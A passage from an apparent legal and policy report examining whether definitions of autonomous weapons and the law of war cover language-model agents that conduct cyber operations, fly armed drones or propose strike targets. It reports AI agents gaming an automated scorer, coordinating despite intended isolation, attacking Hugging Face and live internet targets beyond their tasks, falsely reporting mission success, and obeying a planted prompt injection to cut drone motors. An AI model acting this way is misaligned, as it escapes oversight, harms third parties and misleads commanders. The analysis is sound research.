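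The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 excludes all autonomous cyberspace capabilities and gives no reason. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests one by describing cyber weapons and missile defences as kinds of autonomous weapon that dozens of armed forces already used and other countries broadly accepted. The commentary was about the 2012 directive, but the 2023 version kept the exclusion.

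Wide use does not fully explain why the directive exempts cyber capabilities entirely. Missile defences can skip the senior review but remain subject to the rest of its rules, and the directive could have given cyber capabilities the same partial exemption.

There are other plausible reasons for the exemption. Defensive software may have to isolate an infected computer within seconds, and there is far too much of it for senior officials to review, but this only supports exempting defensive software. Most cyber operations do no physical damage, but the same reason would exempt radar jammers, which the directive covers. Offensive cyber operations already need approval through a separate process. That is a good reason only if the process checks how much a program decides for itself, and its public rules do not require that.

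The exclusion also dates from a time when attack software mostly followed fixed instructions. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread by itself but sabotaged only industrial controllers with a particular configuration. Its developers had chosen the target installation in advance. Agent A's commander has chosen only a network and one point of entry, and leaves the rest to the agent. Even if armed forces accepted programs like Stuxnet, that is weak evidence that they would accept agent A.

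The Geneva text has no clause on cyber operations. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limits its scope, because parties can propose new protocols on further categories of *conventional* weapons. The convention does not define "conventional", but UN bodies have long used it for everything except nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. On that reading, a cyber weapon is conventional by default. However, all five existing protocols deal with physical things: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The inclusion of lasers shows that a conventional weapon does not have to explode or hit anything, but lasers still injure their victims directly, unlike a program that wipes a database.

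Paragraph 25 of the Geneva text also requires a weapon and the capability to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Agent A might meet the second condition, because people can die when a computer that lives depend on shuts down. It is still an open question whether software can be the weapon.

Diplomats may also see no need to settle this in Geneva because the UN has a separate forum for cyber operations, the Global Mechanism. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* describes it as a permanent body that reports to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The Mechanism started work in 2026. But each forum could easily leave autonomous cyber operations to the other.

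The ICRC's definition does not expressly limit autonomous weapons to those that use physical force, but its wording implies that limit. Under the definition, sensor readings trigger strikes, and the sample target profiles in the ICRC position paper include the shape, speed or radar signature of a military vehicle. According to the paper, armies can implement this process with many "weapons, munitions and platforms".

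One could stretch this definition to cover agent A. The paper's examples are only illustrative, and a network scanner provides information about the agent's surroundings, much as a sensor would. The ICRC's main worry also applies, since the commander does not know which machines the agent will hit, or when. The difficulty is the word "force". The ICRC treats disabling a computer as an attack under the law of war, which supports reading "force" broadly, but it also lists cyber operations separately from autonomous weapons. Agent A is therefore probably outside the ICRC's definition, though less clearly than it is outside the Pentagon's.

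### When a cyber operation is an attack

The law of war governs agent A even if definitions of autonomous weapons exclude it, because a state is using it in an armed conflict. But many of the strictest rules apply only to an "attack", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary.

*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains how commanders' duties depend on whether an operation is an attack. Before an attack, commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means that keep civilian harm low, and may not go ahead if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. In other military operations, they must still aim only at military objectives and take constant care to spare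 civilians, but need not weigh civilian harm against military advantage. They may even direct some operations, such as espionage, at civilians.

Hackers can stop an army from finding its own fuel without breaking anything, so it is less clear than with a bomb whether they have committed an act of violence. The *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. An operation that only stops a system from working does not meet this test unless someone has to replace physical parts to restore the system.

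The ICRC disagrees. It considers an operation "designed to disable a computer or a computer network" to be an attack, whether the means are kinetic or cyber, as quoted in *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in the online guide of the NATO centre CCDCOE.

Both sides have reasonable arguments about whether an attack must cause physical damage. In the Cyber Policy Portal collection of national statements, Israel says that the law has always required physical damage, and that this is why some kinds of electronic warfare and economic sanctions have never counted as attacks. The ICRC argues from the purpose of the law. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* reports that the ICRC is particularly concerned about non-physical damage because societies depend on digital systems and data for essential services. The ICRC's reading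 protects civilians better, because a town without electricity for a month suffers much the same whether the enemy bombed the transformer or locked the software that runs it. Israel may well be right about how states used the word "attack" in the past.

Most states have not taken a position on whether a cyber operation can be an attack without physical damage. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 national positions that mention the notion of attack, and six either do not elaborate or call for more study. They class six others (Australia, Czechia, Denmark, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) as restrictive, meaning that these states look for physical damage or for effects like those of a physical weapon. The remaining 12 accept that an operation can be an attack without physical damage. They include Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Pakistan and Slovenia.

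Positions differ within each group. France counts a targeted system's loss of service, even if it is temporary and reversible. Pakistan focuses on the data that critical infrastructure needs. Israel would count a loss of function that leads to physical damage, for example if hackers cut the power to a military airfield and an aircraft crashed as a result.

New Zealand is hard to classify. Its position refers to "loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic read this as permanent loss and call the position restrictive, but CCDCOE lists New Zealand with Bolivia, Ecuador and Guatemala among the states that take the wider view. A count of six against twelve is therefore approximate.

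### Three possible results of agent A's mission

In the first case, agent A only copies the enemy's delivery schedules. This is espionage, and it would not normally count as an attack under either test, because the data are intact and the system still works. If the army uses the schedules to bomb a fuel convoy the next day, the bombing is the attack. The commander has fairly few legal obligations at the copying stage, however freely the agent chose what to break into.

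In the second case, the agent does what the commander asked and disables the logistics database. If the enemy can restore it from backups, this is an attack under the ICRC's test but not under the Tallinn Manual's. Deleting the records also raises a dispute about whether data are an "object" that one can destroy. Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 states with a view on this. Seven regard data as an object, two do not, and two want to consider the question further.

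An army's supply database is a military target under either test, so the operation would probably be lawful. The choice of test matters more if a civilian haulage firm keeps its records on the same server. Under the wider test, the commander has to weigh the loss of those records against the military advantage, and may not use a program that spreads through military and civilian data alike. Under the narrower test, the commander only has to take constant care.

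The wider view therefore makes agent A much harder to use lawfully. Nobody has listed the machines it will enter, so the commander would have to assess harm to civilian systems the agent has not yet found. One solution is to have the agent stop and report before it wipes anything, but it would then be a different system, because agent A works without approvals.

However, the wider view does not always discourage cyber operations. When several military targets offer a similar advantage, Article 57 of the protocol requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Biggio and Kastelic point out that an attacker who could either destroy a data centre or delete the military data inside it may have to delete the data.

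In the third case, the agent shuts down a nearby electricity substation after discovering that the enemy's depot depends on it. A hospital on the same line loses power, and patients in intensive care die. Both tests treat this as an attack if the deaths were reasonably foreseeable. CCDCOE uses almost the same example and lists Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States among the states that count foreseeable indirect harm. Hospitals also have special protection beyond the rules on attacks (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, *Twenty years on*, 2020).

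But the commander did not choose the substation and may not have known it existed. Still, a commander who lets an agent find its own way to stop a fuel depot should expect that it might cut the electricity. The ICRC uses similar reasoning for autonomous weapons when it requires users to assess every possible strike before activation. An army's lawyers could argue that the commander expected only a disabled database, so the deaths were unforeseeable and the operation was never an attack, but this argument would reward commanders for ignorance. The law of war can therefore apply to agent A through the duty to foresee harm, but it has no specific rule on how much freedom a commander may give to software.

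### What cyber agents have done so far

The closest public case to agent A is a September 2025 espionage campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

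Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At their busiest, they made several requests per second, which no human team could match. In one example, an agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. People chose the target organisations and decided when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, when to use stolen passwords, and what data to take.

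The campaign therefore had more human control than agent A, whose commander approves nothing after the start. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the group misused and which could see only what happened on its own service. But Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate how much Claude helped the hackers, except perhaps to advertise its abilities.

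Models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

The institute then built a much harder simulation called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that building it took five months and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier simulations contained a planted weakness for the models to find, but this one did not. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help.

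| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

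These conditions limit the test's relevance to ordinary criminals more than its relevance to agent A. An army might well obtain a model without the safeguards, and agent A's commander gives it a known point of entry. The lack of defenders matters more, since an enemy army at war would presumably be watching its supply network. The law of war may also require agent A to disable one part of the network while sparing everything else, which is a different task from compromising the network. Even so, the test makes it hard to dismiss agent A as speculative, because it shows that a model can work through a well-protected network for many hours with nobody approving its steps.

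### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Agent D raises a different problem, because nobody told it to break into anything. The best-documented real case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

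OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some were given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Many worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents took part. METR concludes that these agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

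METR's data left out a small part of the relevant activity, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR states that OpenAI removed no other information important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

A second case shows that agents can do this without a large group. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on 28 July with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took some. The institute stresses that no agent escaped its test environment, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. The testers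 had also turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and the institute saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

The agents in both cases already had hacking tasks and attacked something other than their assigned target, whereas agent D had an accounting task. It is therefore uncertain how often an ordinary office agent would break into a server. But the cases show that an agent can choose and attack a target nobody named as a step towards a goal that does not require an attack.

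In a sense, these agents were more autonomous than most autonomous weapons. Someone sends a loitering munition to look for a target, but the OpenAI agents decided on their own to pick one. Yet the three definitions barely apply to these agents, because all three start from a weapon, and the Pentagon's and the ICRC's also assume that someone activates it. OpenAI's staff started a test and the employee in example D asked about three invoices, so nobody activated a weapon or ordered an attack.

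The duties that go with the definitions have the same problem. The ICRC's approach would require an accountant to assess an AI assistant's break-ins in advance, which the accountant cannot do without knowing that the assistant can break into servers.

Ordinary criminal law is a more natural fit, but it usually requires intent. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". The employee did not intend the break-in, and a court could not convict the agent because it is not a legal person. The firm might have to compensate the supplier, depending on national law and how carelessly it set the agent's permissions.

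### Rules that already govern military cyber operations

The autonomous weapons definitions exclude cyber operations, but other rules still limit what armed forces can do in networks. Four sets of rules could apply to a military agent such as A, although they mostly concern who approves an operation, what a tool is for or what damage it does.

In the United States, the president decides who may authorise offensive cyber operations. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, from 2018, is classified, but officials have described it as letting the president delegate this authority to the Secretary of Defense, so that operations need not wait for White House approval. US law also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations. The public rules do not distinguish between an operation in which a person types each command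 and one in which an agent chooses which machines to target, though the classified rules might.

A separate US statute requires the Defense Department to report to Congress every quarter on its legal reviews of cyber capabilities it intends to use as weapons, and to notify Congress within 48 hours of using one. US law therefore treats some software as a weapon, even though Directive 3000.09 excludes all cyber capabilities.

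The Air Force's own 2011 instruction, later merged into a broader one on the law of war, required a legal review of any device or software payload intended to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's computer systems or data. It exempted software intended solely to gain access in order to collect data. Agent A would need a review under this rule, because its task is to disable a network. If the same agent were instructed only to copy files, the Air Force could argue that it needed no review, though a new instruction would be enough to make it destructive again.

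Such a review also assumes that lawyers can examine the tool before anyone uses it. They can do this for the attack programs in agent A's store, but the agent adapts those programs during the mission and decides where to run them. A useful review would need to cover how the agent makes these choices. The 2011 rule did not require this but did not prohibit it either, so a careful lawyer could ask for tests of the whole agent.

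UN norms on state conduct are broader and weaker. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. Under one, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. Under another, they should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. None of the norms mentions autonomy, and words such as "intentionally" and "knowingly" are hard to apply to agents. If agent A had shut down the substation in peacetime, its government could say it had intended to damage only a database.

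States have not added much since. They adopted the final report of a five-year working group in July 2025, but Biggio and Kastelic found that it did little on the law of war beyond noting that more states had expressed views. The Global Mechanism can consider new binding obligations, so it could take up autonomy if its members wanted to.

Of the four, only export controls on intrusion software restrict the supply of tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate their export controls, added them in 2013, and the United States began applying its version in 2022. The controls cover products "specially designed" to generate, deliver or control intrusion software, not the intrusion software itself. In 2017, after researchers complained that the rules would hinder their work, the participating states added exceptions for people who share information about security flaws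 or respond to incidents.

"Specially designed" is a test of what something was designed to do, so a general-purpose model easily falls outside it, but the software around the model might not. The group in Anthropic's report built a framework that split attacks into small tasks and assigned them to copies of Claude. A company that sold such a framework abroad might need a licence. But most of the group's other tools were open-source programs for security testing, and Wassenaar generally exempts software that anyone can obtain freely. The controls also apply in the same way whether or not a person must approve each break-in.

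## How an agent selects and engages targets

Agent B controls six armed quadcopters, so it clearly includes a weapon. Whether it is an *autonomous* weapon depends on who selects the targets, and that depends largely on its commander's typed instruction.

### From the order to the strike

Suppose the battalion commander tells the agent at nine in the evening to keep the bridge closed until six. The agent writes a plan in which two drones watch the approach roads, one hovers above the bridge and three wait on the ground to save their batteries. At half past one, a camera picks up a vehicle on the northern road, and the model describes it as a lorry with a canvas cover and no lights. The agent decides that the lorry probably belongs to the enemy. It then chooses whether to attack or to fly a drone low over the road as a warning. If it attacks, it calls the tool that releases a munition, and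 software on the drone opens the clamp.

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, selection happens when the agent chooses the lorry as a target. Spotting, tracking and describing the lorry come earlier, and the directive lets even a semi-autonomous weapon do those things. Paragraph 25 of the Geneva text lists identification separately, so it distinguishes recognising an enemy lorry from choosing to attack it. The ICRC has used "select" more broadly. In a 2015 definition quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026), the word included searching for, detecting and tracking a target, so selection would begin when the drones start watching the road. These differences do not change the result for agent B, because the model does all of this without human intervention.

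All three definitions equate engagement with the use of force, which here means the release of the munition. If a drone only hovers and the driver turns back, the agent has selected a vehicle and acted against it without engaging it. A log of strikes would therefore omit many of the agent's decisions about who counts as the enemy.

In ordinary military practice, selection starts long before a weapon is launched. Sari describes NATO's procedure, in which political leaders first decide what kinds of target forces may consider. Staff then find candidates, check the intelligence, confirm that each one is lawful and rank them. Just before the attack, the crew confirms that it has the right target. An autonomous weapon normally takes over only the last few steps. Israel's Harpy drone searches for radar signals by itself, but people have already decided that enemy radars are lawful targets, compiled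 the library of signals it matches against and set how close a match must be.

Sari thinks it is unrealistic, for now, to expect a deployed weapon to carry out the whole procedure. The weapon would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, access to the wider intelligence network, and judgments about sources and context that machine learning cannot reliably make. Computing power is less of an obstacle for agent B because its model can run in a distant data centre, although the enemy might then jam the link. Unreliable judgment is a reason not to hand these decisions to the agent, but an army could still do so.

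### Three orders to the same system

The commander could give agent B a much narrower order, such as "destroy this convoy", with a photograph of eight lorries and their position. The agent still has to find the lorries, follow them and decide when to strike, but a person has chosen the specific target group. Under the directive, this would be semi-autonomous use. The Geneva exclusion for targets that people have determined would apply, and the ICRC would not call the weapon autonomous.

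In the order "Destroy armoured vehicles on the bridge", the commander specifies a class of target, and the agent picks the individual vehicles, including any that arrive hours later. All three definitions treat this as autonomous. Adding one word could reverse that result. If the commander types "Destroy *the* armoured vehicles on the bridge" while three are crossing, the commander has probably selected those three. If a fourth arrives ten minutes later, the agent has to work out from the word "the" whether the order includes it.

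The instruction "keep the bridge closed" specifies only an effect. The agent has to decide what would keep the bridge closed, which vehicles or people threaten that, and which of them to attack. In practice, it writes its own target description. It might start with "military vehicles approaching from the north", then add lorries without lights after one of them gets across.

| | "Destroy this convoy" | "Destroy armoured vehicles on the bridge" | "Keep the bridge closed" |
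|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what kind of thing to attack | Commander | Commander | Agent |
| Who picks the particular targets | Commander | Agent | Agent |
| Pentagon directive | Semi-autonomous use | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Geneva text | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| ICRC definition | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Probably autonomous |

The model, drones and permissions are the same in all three cases, so the sentence alone moves the system across the line. Sari points out that some existing homing missiles, which normally lock on to a target their operator has in mind, come close to selecting targets themselves if the operator lets them hit any member of a class within a search area. A US paper to the Geneva experts, CCW GGE (2019), also noted that the legal requirements could depend on how a commander uses a weapon's autonomous functions. But unlike a missile that homes on radars,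 which will not start attacking lorries however wide its search area, Agent B can switch from one kind of target to another without new programming.

The directive can cover this case, though awkwardly. Agent B is autonomous by capability, whatever the commander types, so the easiest way to exempt it from senior review is to show that it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system", in the words of the Department of Defense's review flow chart. A text box that accepts any order does not fit that description well. The builder could add software that rejects orders naming a class or an effect, but it would have to interpret ordinary language correctly, including the difference between "armoured vehicles" and "the armoured vehicles". Without such a filter, a commander could break the rule against unapproved autonomous use by leaving out a word.

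One bill in the US Congress, S. 4697, would largely remove the distinction. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention or communication. Agent B would meet this definition even with the convoy order, because it engages the lorries by itself and the "or" makes that sufficient. Many guided missiles might also meet the definition for the same reason.

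### When the target group scatters

The line between a specific group and a class was already unclear before anyone connected a language model to a drone. In Just Security's example, a tank formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives, which raises the same problem whatever software the drones run. According to Just Security, searching for the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the drones stayed inside their assigned search area. If the drones then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation as a target was responsible.

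The directive's entry on "fire and forget" missiles requires their seekers to be as likely as possible to find only the selected targets, which could serve as a standard. A swarm that reaches a wood 20 minutes late and looks for anything resembling a tank would have trouble meeting it. The entry covers only homing munitions, but the department could extend it to drones.

An agent could make the problem smaller or larger. If one of agent B's drones followed the convoy from the moment of approval, it could keep track of each lorry after the group split up, and the targets would still be the ones the commander selected. If the drones lost sight of the convoy, the model might identify a similar lorry three kilometres away as probably one of the eight, which would come close to a new selection. In a post for the Lieber Institute, Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the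 particular object under attack, not just to its category. So it would not be enough that the commander had approved a lorry of that type.

### Activation of an agent that keeps running

The directive's definition begins with "once activated", but the glossary does not define activation. Activating a missile roughly means launching it, while activating agent B could mean starting the software, typing the order or sending up the first drone.

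The choice matters if these events are days apart. Suppose a technician starts the agent on Monday and the commander types the bridge order on Wednesday. An army's lawyers could argue that activation happened on Monday, that Wednesday's order was a "further intervention by an operator", and that the agent is therefore not autonomous. This argument is weak because the agent can select and attack targets after Wednesday's order without further human input. In a 2025 paper that Sari quotes, the United States described a system that, after activation, can "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target" without an operator. On that description, activation is best understood as the last human input the agent needs before it can attack. This problem mostly does not arise under paragraph 25, which does not mention activation.

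A scheduled agent is harder to classify. The commander might tell agent B to run at ten every night, check for enemy traffic and close the bridge if it finds any. On the twelfth night, a timer might start the agent while the commander is asleep. The directive would still cover the agent, because the definition does not specify who or what must activate the weapon.

The time of activation matters more to the ICRC, which expects the user to have judged every possible strike by then. If the agent was activated when the commander wrote the schedule, the commander had to foresee nearly two weeks of traffic. If the timer activates the agent anew each time it goes off, nobody makes that judgment that night.

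Sari thinks the ICRC is wrong to place verification at activation, even for ordinary autonomous weapons. There is no particular vehicle to verify at that point, so the duty to verify must continue while the weapon runs. Sari also cites a SIPRI study that left open how long an advance assessment stays valid. That should probably depend on how fast the facts change. An assessment that a road is empty might stay valid for one night, but it would no longer be valid by morning if refugees had started using the bridge.

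According to Sari, an army can deal with legal judgments that arise after a weapon is activated in three ways. The weapon can return control to a person, make the judgment itself or call off the attack. Returning control takes time, but the delay matters less for agent B than for a gun firing at missiles, since a lorry may take several minutes to reach the bridge. Calling off the attack would be the easiest rule to build, but the drones might then hardly ever attack on a bridge that civilians use.

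### Agents as operators

An agent can also start other agents. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with unarmed drones. One model received the camera images from all the drones and wrote each drone an instruction, such as "go to the sign at the far left and read it". A separate agent for each drone then carried out the instruction.

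If agent B worked this way, its commanding model might pick out a lorry and tell the agent flying drone 3 to destroy it. Considered alone, drone 3 has received a target as specific as the convoy. But an army's argument that drone 3 is semi-autonomous because its "operator" selected the lorry would fail under all three definitions, because each means intervention by a person, which no chain of agents can supply.

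The same reasoning applies if the commanding agent launches an ordinary homing missile at a tank it has chosen. Even if the army bought the missile as a semi-autonomous weapon, the agent and the missile together work as an autonomous weapon because no operator has selected the tank. It would make little sense to exclude a missile that the agent launches on its own initiative, since people are even less involved in that case, although "further intervention" could be read as implying an earlier intervention by a person.

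The more practical danger is that a system records an operator's approval when no person has given any. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes software that required confirmation before dangerous commands, such as cutting a drone's motors. The software sent a warning and a one-time code to the model rather than to a person, and carried out the command only if the model returned the code. When the researchers planted an instruction to cut the motors, Grok 4.20 with reasoning off returned the code and cut the motors in all ten simulated trials, but with reasoning on it refused every time. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a second confirmation step that the model can neither read nor write, such as a physical button. An armed system would need at least this safeguard before anyone could treat a confirmation as an operator's decision.

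### What language models have done with drones

Researchers have used language models to fly drones in simulators and in small spaces. In an early trial, *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), the best combination of a language model and a vision model completed 40 per cent of its missions. Later trials used newer models and different tasks, so comparing their percentages with this one does not show how fast performance has improved.

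Park and colleagues gave ten models a camera image and a choice of four actions: fly towards a point in the image, turn, pause to think, or declare arrival. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 64.4 per cent of simulated single-drone flights. Moving targets were harder, partly because the slower models took about three seconds to make each decision. In real flights, Gemini lost the moving target in all ten attempts.

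The models did much better when they commanded other agents. With four simulated drones, Gemini succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts when it flew them all itself and in 93 per cent when it gave orders to one agent per drone. In the hardest task, as in the bridge order, the instruction did not name the destination. The drones had to read numbers on three signs, and the commander had to add them up and send a drone into the corridor marked with the total. Gemini and Claude Opus 5 each did this in eight of ten simulated attempts. With two real drones, Gemini succeeded in five of six attempts and Claude in three of six.

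These success rates would be misleading for weapons. An attempt counted as a success if any drone declared arrival close enough to the right target while that target was in view. Wrong declarations by that drone or any other did not make the attempt a failure. In one task, four drones could each fly to a different car and read its number plate, and the attempt succeeded once the drone at the right car declared arrival. If every declaration had released a munition, the same attempt might have destroyed the other three cars first.

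Ramos Silva and Burke ran 1,037 scored trials in which models flew drones by calling tools, much as agent B does. However, the models did not interpret camera images. On one of the two autopilots, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90 per cent of routine simulated missions. Models also passed 25 of 27 scored flights with real drones, inside netted cages, with a safety pilot holding a switch that could cut the motors.

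The models had no clock. When asked to hold position for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. Agent B would therefore need separate software to enforce an order that ends at six. The models also reported success after half of the 124 failed flights. One reported its mission complete while giving a position 1,209 metres from its takeoff point. A commander who relied on agent B's reports might wrongly believe that the bridge was closed or that a strike had hit its target.

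The limits outside the model were more reliable. In 62 trials, models sent commands that would have taken the drone beyond its permitted area, and the software refused every one. This is good evidence that a builder can confine agent B to the bridge, but such limits do not help the agent decide which lorry to attack there. Ramos Silva and Burke did not test ambiguous instructions or changes of plan during a flight, and the bridge order involves both.

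### Pentagon swarms and fielded weapons

The US military is also seeking similar systems. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group launched a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. The Decoder reports that the contest was to last six months, with five phases from software development to real-world testing. NextGen Defense describes the product, called Orchestrator, as software that takes spoken or typed commands and controls drones in the air, on land and at sea.

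OpenAI's part appears to be limited. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said its technology would only turn commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). The Decoder also describes OpenAI's role as voice control only, but says Elon Musk's company xAI is working on the whole project. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

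Whether OpenAI's translation role stays separate from targeting depends on how specific the spoken orders are. The limit on its role is meaningful if the software only converts "send drone 3 to the bridge" into coordinates. But an order to "keep the bridge closed" doesn't specify flight commands or targets. If the software turned that order into "attack vehicles in this area", it would have written the target description, even if another company's program then chose the vehicles.

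None of these trials or reports shows a language model choosing targets for a weapon in the field. Fielded weapons that find their own targets use narrower methods. Besides the Harpy, the Lieber Institute post discusses the Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb, which compares camera images with features of target types learned before the strike. But the public record may be out of date. In January, the Department of War called for first demonstrations of its lead AI projects within six months, and it put some of its other AI work in a classified annex.

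### Orders that leave the target open

There is a good case that the existing definitions already cover agent B, because it selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The definitions depend on what a system does, not on whether it uses a radar library or a language model. If the directive applies, agent B must also go through its reviews and tests. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is a fair description of an agent deciding that unlit lorries are hostile.

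But the definitions put the bridge order in the same category as the order to destroy armoured vehicles, although the commander decides much less in the bridge order. According to Sari, most people who work on autonomous weapons assume that the weapons do not define their own target sets. Many of the proposed duties depend on that assumption. For example, the directive's rule on reviewing modified weapons again compares their "intended target sets", but nobody has specified a target set for agent B.

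The Geneva text, the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, has a similar gap. The bridge order sets two of the draft's practical limits, area and duration, and the drones' supply of munitions limits the number of attacks, but nothing limits the types of target. The draft's rule on mission parameters does not close this gap. An agent that decides for itself what counts as a target has arguably not modified a parameter, because the commander never set one.

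The commander cannot rely on how the agent behaved on earlier nights to predict what it will do. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes that a language model may steer a swarm differently even when its inputs are identical.

The definitions cover agent B, but they do not single out the decision that a person most needs to make. Changing the words "select" and "engage" would not help much, since the agent already does both. It would be more useful to require a person to approve a description of the permitted targets before the agent can release a munition. The agent could draft that description, as long as the commander read and approved it before the first drone took off.

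## Agents that choose targets while others fire

Agent C, the headquarters agent, picks targets and matches each one with a crew. An officer approves the proposals and the crew fires, so most officials would call agent C decision support. That label fits less well if the officer approves nearly everything, because the agent has then chosen the target, the weapon and, by timing its proposal, roughly when the strike happens.

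### From software to weapon

Armed forces already have software that does much of agent C's job. Orchestration software combines sensor data, chooses or ranks targets, and assigns effectors (the means of delivering force, such as shells or armed drones) to them. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. According to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, it now combines data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots.

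The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Decoder, citing the Guardian and the Washington Post, reported that Maven, running Anthropic's model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets during the 2026 war against Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A general-purpose model was therefore already part of a system much like agent C.

A message usually links such software to a weapon. The software records the target's position, description and priority, and adds a suggested crew and munition. Once approved, this record becomes an order on the crew's screen. If the army replaces the crew with a drone that accepts orders from the network, the approval itself launches the strike. Agent C would not have to change, because it would still only submit proposals.

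At present the link usually involves several people. Bondar and Mande count three to six people in a typical strike by one small attack drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to attack. They think armed forces can only manage large numbers of drones if software takes over much of this work.

### Three ways to approve a target

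How much the officer's approval adds depends on how the headquarters works. In a careful headquarters, the officer opens the video behind each proposal, checks that the position is current, looks for civilians nearby and rejects some of the targets. In a hurried one, the officer sees a queue of coordinates and priority scores and approves each within seconds, without opening the evidence. In a third, the screen shows a countdown, and the order goes out after a minute unless the officer stops it.

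If a gun crew carries out the orders, none of these arrangements makes the system autonomous under the Pentagon directive, the Geneva text or the ICRC definition. All three definitions require that the system can attack without human intervention, and the crew intervenes by firing, even if the officer is not watching the countdown. The definitions count firing by either an artillery crew or a drone pilot as human intervention, although a pilot with a camera has a better chance of noticing a mistake. An artillery crew often has only the coordinates of a place several kilometres away, and cannot tell whether it is a command post or a clinic.

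The answer changes if the orders go straight to armed drones that fly to the target and attack it without a pilot:

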